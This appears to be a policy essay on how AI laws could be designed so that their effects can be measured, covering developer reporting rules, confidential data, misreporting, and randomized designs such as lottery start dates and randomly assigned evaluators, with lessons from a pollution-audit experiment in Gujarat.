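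A company that had reported once would also have had to confirm, for the next seven quarters, that it had nothing new to report. In most data, a missing return could mean either no activity or no reply, and these confirmations would have let the government distinguish the two. They would not have helped with companies that planned from the start to stay below 10^26 operations, because those companies would never have had to file a first report.

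In *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, Bullock (2024) thought the Commerce Department's proposed reporting requirements for advanced AI models were likely to last unless the next administration scrapped them. The department had not finalised the rule by November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) in AGORA, a database of AI laws. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the rule (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026).

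The rule would still have left many gaps in the test data. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that Biden's order required companies to report the results of the tests they chose to do, but never required them to run any particular evaluation.

### The testing framework of 2026

The federal government now examines some models before release, under a June 2026 order that asks developers for access up to 30 days beforehand. An earlier plan allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq. Researchers need dated tests of unreleased models by someone other than the developer, and in principle these examinations produce them.

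But Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported in August that the administration did not plan to publish which models the framework covers, what thresholds it uses, or which "trusted partners" get early access. The method for deciding which models are covered may be classified. A researcher who doesn't know the threshold can't look for models bunched just below it, or even tell which developers are covered.

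Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, sued in September to obtain the Trump administration's AI testing framework, the names of the participants and the legal basis (*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government declined to produce key documents despite an agreement it had reached with the group that month. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's list of the 30 withheld records, which total 60 pages. One is the seven-page framework itself, and 28 are messages to AI companies, dated from June to September, that name the partners cleared to use a model before its release.

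The government argues that disclosure could gravely damage national security and that the partners' names come from confidential customer lists. These arguments may justify hiding the names, but they are weaker reasons to hide how many models the government examined and when, which is most of what an evaluation would need.

### Business surveys

Governments have long surveyed companies about research. The Commerce Department bureau that proposed the 2024 rule also studies industries that matter to defence, and most of its surveys cover staff, research spending and investment. According to Bullock, it studied the AI industry this way in 1994.

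These surveys could supply the yearly company figures if they changed in two ways. They would have to ask about safety separately, because the OECD's Frascati Manual, the international standard for measuring research, has no safety category and generally leaves out routine testing. They would also have to run every year, because a single survey gives a baseline but no trend, and a synthetic control needs data from many periods before the law.

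### Trade secrets

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this information private. Rivals could use the size and dates of a training run to work out when the next model is coming, and a detailed account of a test for dangerous capabilities could help somebody misuse the model.

Statistics offices routinely let researchers use confidential data. The US Census Bureau, for example, holds confidential returns from a very large number of businesses. Researchers whose projects it approves swear an oath of secrecy, work with the data under secure conditions, and can publish only results that the bureau has reviewed. More than one team should have access to any AI data, since studies by Valentine and by Hegde and colleagues reached opposite conclusions about the same patent law.

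Secure access protects confidentiality less well when there are only a dozen companies. An average over 10,000 firms reveals almost nothing about any one of them, but if a table reports the total for two developers, each can subtract its own figure and learn the other's. A synthetic control study of one developer would reveal that developer's figures by design. Researchers could instead publish less revealing results, such as the p-value from a permutation test or the direction of a change, but readers would then be less able to check the findings.

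Delaying publication solves part of the confidentiality problem. If models keep growing at the recent pace, a two-year-old record will describe a model about a sixteenth the size of the newest, so the older model's size and dates will be of little use to a rival. Researchers could study the confidential data immediately and publish the company-level figures two years later. Descriptions of dangerous tests might have to stay private for longer.

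SB 53 requires a company that redacts a published document to keep the unredacted information for five years. This preserves, perhaps by accident, some material for measuring the effects of regulation. No provision lets researchers read it, but a later law could.

### Misreporting

Companies would fill in most of the table themselves, and some would shade their answers. Exaggeration doesn't always spoil a comparison, because a constant error cancels out when the researcher subtracts "before" from "after":

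$$\text{estimate} = \text{true effect} + (\text{overstatement after} - \text{overstatement before})$$

Suppose outsiders tested 50% of models before a law and 60% after it. If companies overstate both figures by 5 points, the estimated rise is still 10 points. If the law gives companies more reason to report a high figure, and they overstate the second one by 15 points instead, the estimated rise is 20 points. This error arises because the law changes how honestly companies report, so it is likely to be largest in the data that regulators use to punish companies.

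The Census Bureau avoids much of this because American law prevents the government from using a company's return against it. OpenAI asked for something similar in 2024. According to Bullock, it wanted the Commerce Department to collect only standardised information and to use it solely to ensure that safe and reliable AI remained available. Standard questions would help researchers, who need the same questions every year, but such a strict limit on use might forbid them from using the answers to evaluate a law.

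If a government promises not to punish companies for their answers, the regulator can't use those answers to catch violations. The government could collect data separately for enforcement and for statistics, and let researchers match the two sets by model number. Large differences between a company's two accounts of the same model would also be informative.

Fines alone are unlikely to stop developers from filing false returns. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable mistakes made in good faith, and sets a maximum penalty of $1 million. If an inspector checks one return in ten and catches half of the false ones, the expected penalty for lying is at most 0.1 × 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $50,000, or 0.01% of the revenue of the smallest company that the law treats as large.

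Spot checks are still worth doing because they show how much error the data contain. If a regulator checks 30 rows and finds three wrong, the estimated error rate is 10%, though with so few checks the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 27%. Researchers can use that estimate to correct their results. In the earlier bunching example, where misplaced models cut the difference from 12 to 6, a researcher who knew the error rate was 25% could divide 6 by 1 − 2 × 0.25 to recover the original 12.

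Inspectors could also compare developers' returns with what staff say. *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024), the Future of Life Institute's comment on the 2024 rule, proposed a confidential reporting channel for workers and a registry of large collections of chips. IAPS's comment, *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, proposed a voluntary channel for staff and third parties. Staff reports are especially useful for abandoned models, which no customer or outside tester has seen.

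*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which influenced SB 53, discusses immunity for people who report problems, as in the American system for reporting aviation safety incidents. Immunity probably brings in more reports, so if a government introduced it halfway through a study, the number of reported incidents would probably rise even if developers' conduct stayed the same.

### Burden

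The Commerce Department estimated that its rule would take 5,000 hours a year in total and apply to at most 15 companies. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months' work for one person. The proposed table would require more data, but training logs and EU files already contain much of it. The cost is trivial for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model.

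A comparison group depends on answers from small developers, who could be given a shorter form. It could ask only for compute, dates, release decisions and a list of tests, without the results.

Anthropic asked for reports every six months instead of every three. Researchers would lose almost no information about past events, as long as each row gives exact dates, but they would lose more about plans. If each report covered only the next six months of plans, each planned run would appear only once before it began, and a change of plan would be much harder to see.

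Governments can also avoid asking companies for the same information twice. SB 53 lets California accept a federal incident report in place of its own if the federal standard is at least as strict. If California, New York and the EU agreed on one form and one numbering system, companies would have less to fill in, and researchers could follow a model across all three jurisdictions.

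## Could laws be written so that their effects can be measured?

If a law binds every developer on the same day, even good records can't show its effect, because there is no one to compare those developers with. But legislators decide who must comply, when, and who checks, and they can make some of those decisions at random. The best test of this idea comes from pollution audits in India, where economists measured both what auditors reported and what factories did.

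### Factory auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that are likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit by a private firm. Each factory chose and paid its auditor. The factories reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, but the required sampling cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind of factory, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

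*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that changed this arrangement for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, with the regulator's cooperation. For two years, the researchers assigned those factories auditors at random and paid the auditors from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning. Auditors earned a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year. In the second, pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

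Towards the end, the colleges also checked some factories that had kept the old system. The table gives the particulate (soot and dust) results for those factories.

| Particulate readings under the old system | Auditors' reports | Colleges' checks |
|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit | 93% | 41% |
| Just within it (75% to 100% of the limit) | 73% | 19% |

The auditors' figures bunch below the limit and the real emissions do not.

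Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut that by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Better auditors can't explain the change, because many audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly where the factory wasn't paying them.

About six months after the last audit visits, a survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories with assigned auditors. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The size of the reduction is uncertain because a few very dirty factories in the comparison group raise the estimate. Capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

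These results are consistent because the dirtiest factories made the cuts, and many of them stayed above the limit. Those factories were also the most likely to face severe penalties. When inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases, compared with under 10% when the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest audits changed conduct where the regulator was likely to act on them. An AI law that improved audits but never led to a penalty might make reports more accurate without changing what developers do.

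Duflo and colleagues applied all the changes as one package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but that comparison was not randomized.

### Evaluators for a dozen developers

Illinois requires outside evaluation. A state with such a requirement could itself choose each developer's evaluator from an approved list and pay the evaluator from a levy on developers. This would depart from normal practice, since in every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited company hired its own auditor.

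A law could require two evaluators for each model, one hired by the developer and one drawn by lot. Assigning evaluators to six developers and letting six others hire their own would give much less information. Suppose that, under the paired design, the hired evaluator gives the more reassuring verdict on 15 of 20 models. If the two kinds of evaluator were equally lenient, the hired one would be more reassuring on 15 or more models only about 2% of the time. The paired design could therefore detect bias in safety reports even in a small industry.

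This comparison is harder to interpret for AI than for factories. The engineering colleges measured the same chemicals at the same outlets as the auditors, but two evaluators of an AI model may use different tests, and the hired evaluator may have better access to the model. To make their results comparable, a law would have to give both evaluators the same access and a shared set of core tests.

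Random assignment could in principle also help measure how evaluations affect release decisions. If some evaluators are stricter than others, developers randomly assigned to strict ones will get more bad reports by chance. Researchers could then check whether those developers delay more releases, a method already used with patent examiners and appeal judges. But the study of appeal judges needed more than a thousand cases, and it would take many years to accumulate that many AI releases.

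Evaluators also have to learn a developer's systems before they can judge them. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where this takes a lot of work, as in financial auditing. This is sensible, but each random draw then covers several models, which leaves fewer independent comparisons.

### Start dates drawn by lot

A law could bind six of twelve developers in its first year and the other six a year later, with a public draw to decide the order. The permutation tests in earlier examples relied on the assumption that each developer was equally likely to be covered, and the draw would make that assumption true.

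There are 924 ways to choose six developers from twelve. Suppose six of the twelve have published some document, such as a training-data summary, by the end of the first year. For each gap between the two groups, the table gives the chance of one at least that large in the law's favour if the law had no effect.

| Early group that published | Late group that published | Chance if the law did nothing |
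|---|---|---|
| 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0.1% |
| 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 4% |
| 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 28% |

Only a nearly complete response would stand out. For outcomes on a scale, a standard approximation gives the smallest effect that a study would usually detect:

$$\text{smallest detectable effect} \approx 2.8 \times \sigma \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcome among developers, or how much they differ for reasons other than the law, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. The factor of 2.8 corresponds to an 80% chance of a result that is significant at the 5% level. With six developers in each group, it rises to about 3.1, and the smallest detectable effect is about 1.8σ. If the share of releases tested by outsiders has a standard deviation of 15 points, the law would have to raise that share by about 27 points for the effect to be detectable.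 Detecting an effect of 0.21σ, the size of the fall in pollution in Gujarat, would take about 700 developers in total.

Researchers could use phased starts to detect a new kind of document or a drastic change in procedures. Withheld models are probably too rare for this method to work, and catastrophes certainly are.

Choosing at random which developers a law applies to mainly helps by keeping the effects of other events from being mistaken for the law's. If the EU had randomly chosen which developers faced fines from August 2026, both groups would still have read about the Hugging Face break-in that July. A later difference between the groups would therefore be due to the fines, including any extra fear of enforcement that the break-in had caused.

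The draw should take place when the law is enacted, with a baseline from before then. If it came a week before the law started, all twelve developers would already have prepared, and the comparison would miss those preparations. Late starters might still copy early ones or build one process early because the law will eventually apply to them, and either would shrink the measured effect.

European law already phases in some duties, but it does not assign the start dates at random. According to the European Parliament, the duties for high-risk AI systems will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products. For the eight months in between, hiring software will be covered and the AI in a medical device will not. These markets differ so much that a comparison would rely heavily on the assumption that they would have followed parallel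 trends without the law. Assigning start dates at random within each category would have avoided this problem. Because far more companies make high-risk systems than train the most capable models, a comparison could also detect smaller effects.

### Drawing models for audit

The EU's code of practice requires outside evaluation but allows exceptions. According to CSIS, a developer may skip it if the model is similar to one already considered safe, or if the developer can't find suitable experts. The models that outsiders evaluate will therefore differ from the rest, so comparing the two groups would reveal little about the effects of evaluation.

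If a regulator instead chose models to audit at random, the unit of analysis would be the model. Suppose twelve developers each release four models a year and the regulator audits two of each developer's models. With 24 audited and 24 unaudited models, the smallest detectable effect falls to about 0.8σ, and σ itself should be smaller because models from one company share its practices. The regulator would also need to measure all 48 models, for example by running the same short test on each one three months after release. The results could show whether audits lead developers to fix problems.

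It would not show whether the threat of an audit makes developers more careful, since every model faces the same threat before the draw. To measure that, the regulator could tell six developers that each of their models has a 20% chance of being audited, and tell the other six that the chance is 80%. This would again compare twelve companies, so it could detect only very large effects.

Developers might also apply what they learn from one audit to their other models, which would improve safety but make the comparison less reliable. There is a tentative parallel in Gujarat, where auditors who had recently had a reading checked at one factory under the old system reported more accurately at other factories under that system.

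### Trials in a sandbox

A regulatory sandbox lets companies try a new product on a limited number of customers under a regulator's supervision. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first, for financial technology firms, and admitted 118 of them in five groups between November 2016 and April 2019. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) compared firms that had already entered with firms that would enter later, and found that those already in raised about 15% more capital over the two years after entry.

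The waiting firms make a good comparison group because the regulator eventually picked them too, so they resemble the entrants more than rejected applicants would. The regulator did not choose the order at random, but Cornelli and colleagues found no difference in trends before entry, and the date of entry was unrelated to firms' observable characteristics. They got almost the same figure when they matched the entrants with similar firms that never took part. The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), adds that entrants were more likely to survive and patented more.

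Firms outside the sandbox may also have gained. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) found evidence of benefits to others. If the comparison firms shared those benefits, the 15% estimate is too low. A bigger limitation for safety rules is that the estimate measures money raised from investors, and a firm can raise more without treating customers any better.

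The CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that every EU country must open an AI sandbox by 2 August 2027, and that the AI Office may run one for the whole EU, with priority for smaller companies. The leading developers are therefore unlikely to be the main participants. If a sandbox has more qualified applicants than places, it could admit them by lottery and also track the applicants who weren't chosen, which would provide the random comparison that the British study lacked.

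A regulatory sandbox is unusually good for studying companies' internal procedures, because the regulator can watch the testing. But a company that has volunteered for supervision may behave better in the sandbox than outside it, so even a well-run lottery for admission would measure how companies behave while being watched.

### A plan published before the law starts

An evaluation plan stops an evaluator from choosing the comparison group that gives the result they want, though it does not create a comparison group. With so few developers, the choice of group has a large effect on the estimate. In the earlier test on eight framework revisions, the estimate more than doubled when the baseline moved by a few months.

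The plan would name the baseline date, the comparison group, the statistical test and the main outcome, as in a registered clinical trial. It should name few outcomes, because a researcher who tests five unrelated ones at the 5% level has a 23% chance of at least one false positive, and one who tests twenty has a 64% chance. Three would be enough, one each for documents, procedures and decisions. These could be the share of models with a risk summary, the hours of outside testing, and the number of releases that a developer delayed after a test.

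Developers would read the plan and could improve whatever it measures. The evaluator could keep part of the plan private until the study ends, publishing only a hash of that part beforehand so that readers could later check that nobody had changed the text.

### The reviews that laws already require

The AI Act has a long review clause. The European Commission's *Article 112* page sets out the main deadlines in the text of the Act:

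| Deadline | What the Commission must do |
|---|---|
| Every year | Assess whether to amend the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Evaluate the AI Office, and report on whether supervision needs strengthening |
| 2 August 2029 | Publish a review of the whole Act, including how enforcement is organised |
| 2 August 2031 | Assess enforcement again after the first years of application |

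None of these reviews requires an estimate of what would have happened without the Act. The 2028 report must consider the number of companies that enter the market after the Act applies, but that count can't show how many companies the Act kept out or attracted. The closest the Act comes to requiring such an estimate is its wording on the "impact and effectiveness" of voluntary codes of conduct for systems that are not high-risk. Companies choose whether to adopt these codes, so even that review would need a way to separate a code's effect from existing differences between companies that adopt it and those that don't.

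The European Commission completed its first yearly assessment, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), in May 2026. It consulted governments and other interested parties and sorted 3,791 incidents from an OECD database that relies mostly on media coverage. About 30% were relevant enough to examine closely. The Commission acknowledged that the database was neither complete nor verified, and gave only rough proportions.

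The assessment found a gap in the ban on certain AI practices, which did not cover systems that generate sexual images of children or of people who had not consented. That finding concerns what the law should prohibit. The incidents dated from January 2024 to May 2025, which includes the first four months of the bans, but the Commission did not use them to test whether the bans had changed anything. That was the right decision, because in these data a rise in press coverage would have looked like a rise in harm.

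California's review is narrower and does not have to estimate what the law changed. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify who is covered and whether companies can know before they start training if they will be covered.

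If the law defines who is covered in a way outsiders can verify, researchers can sort developers into groups without relying on the companies. If California raised the compute threshold, the law would stop covering some developers but not others, and researchers could see which practices the first group dropped. However, a company that knows the exact threshold early can plan to stay below it.

A clause that required a causal estimate could be a single sentence, such as "Before this chapter takes effect, the department shall publish a plan to estimate how much the chapter changes the share of frontier models that independent evaluators test before release, compared with what would have happened without it."

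### Does one national rule destroy the evidence?

Lisa Larrimore Ouellette reviewed Williams's survey of patent research for the legal journal Jotwell in 2017. She blamed part of the shortage of evidence on the centralisation and global harmonisation of patent law. Economists learn from differences between places, periods and technologies, and treaties had removed many of those differences.

The same objection applies to US plans for a single federal rule on AI. According to CSIS, a December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House proposed that Congress override state laws it considers cumbersome. CSIS argues that the states are useful test beds whose results should inform federal law. Supporters of a single rule reply that companies should not have to follow fifty different ones.

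Replacing state laws with a uniform federal law would lose less evidence about the most capable models than the patent experience suggests. A developer releases the same model in all fifty states, so comparing Illinois with Texas would miss most of what an Illinois law changed. State differences are much more informative about local uses of AI, such as hiring software in New York City, where employers in other cities can serve as a comparison. A federal law could also phase in its duties for developers in random order until they applied to all. That would produce better evidence about the leading developers than differing state laws would, and companies would still have only one set of rules to learn.

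### Is it fair to treat rivals differently?

A developer that drew the early start date could object that its rival gained a year's advantage by luck. Competition in AI moves fast enough to make this a serious complaint, and it could lead to a legal challenge. American courts usually accept different treatment of businesses if it has a rational purpose, while EU law requires an objective justification for treating comparable cases differently. Finding out whether a rule works is a plausible reason under either standard, but a court might still ask why the government could not find out some other way.

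Laws already treat similar companies differently for weaker reasons. A company that released a model on the European market on 1 August 2025 has two more years to comply than one that released a model a day later. A lottery at least gives every company the same chance, and none can lobby for a better place in it.

The government can also spread the burden across developers. Suppose a law contains two duties, such as publishing risk summaries and accepting outside tests. Six developers could start with the first and six with the second, and all twelve would have both after a year. Every developer would have a new duty from the first day, and each group would be the comparison for the other until the year ended. This works only if one duty does not affect performance on the other, so the two should be as unrelated as possible. Compensation can also ease the burden. In Gujarat, the factories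 that got stricter auditors no longer had to pay for them.

The other objection is that for a year the rule would not protect the public from half the developers. The reply depends on how bad a single failure could be. If a safeguard is cheap and might prevent a disaster, the law should impose it on all developers at once, and the lottery should decide only matters such as how often each developer is audited.

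### Should evidence come before rules?

In *Science* in 2025, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that scientific understanding should inform AI policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence. Taken strictly, the first part would mean waiting for proof that a rule is necessary and effective. The same year, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks. They pointed to the debates over tobacco and fossil fuels, where calls for more evidence had helped delay regulation. They wanted the first rules to help people find and study the risks.

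Both positions support rules that generate evidence. They differ most over what a government should do while the evidence is missing. The warning about delay is strong on practical grounds, because some evidence can exist only after a rule does. The Commission wrote in its first assessment that a more substantive evaluation of the bans would be possible only after they had applied for at least a year.

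Evidence that a law makes catastrophes less likely might never arrive. Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, and a law would cut that to 1%. The chance of a decade without a disaster is then 82% without the law and 90% with it, so ten years without one would be only weak evidence that the law worked. A government that demanded proof of reduced harm could wait indefinitely, even if the law worked.

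The argument for requiring evidence still counts against rules that nobody plans to check. An ineffective duty takes up safety staff's time and may falsely reassure the public, and companies that have built departments to comply with it may have little interest in its repeal. It is reasonable to ask legislators to write into the law a comparison that will provide evidence about companies' conduct on a fixed date. They can do this without delaying the rule, as long as they decide on the comparison before the law takes effect.
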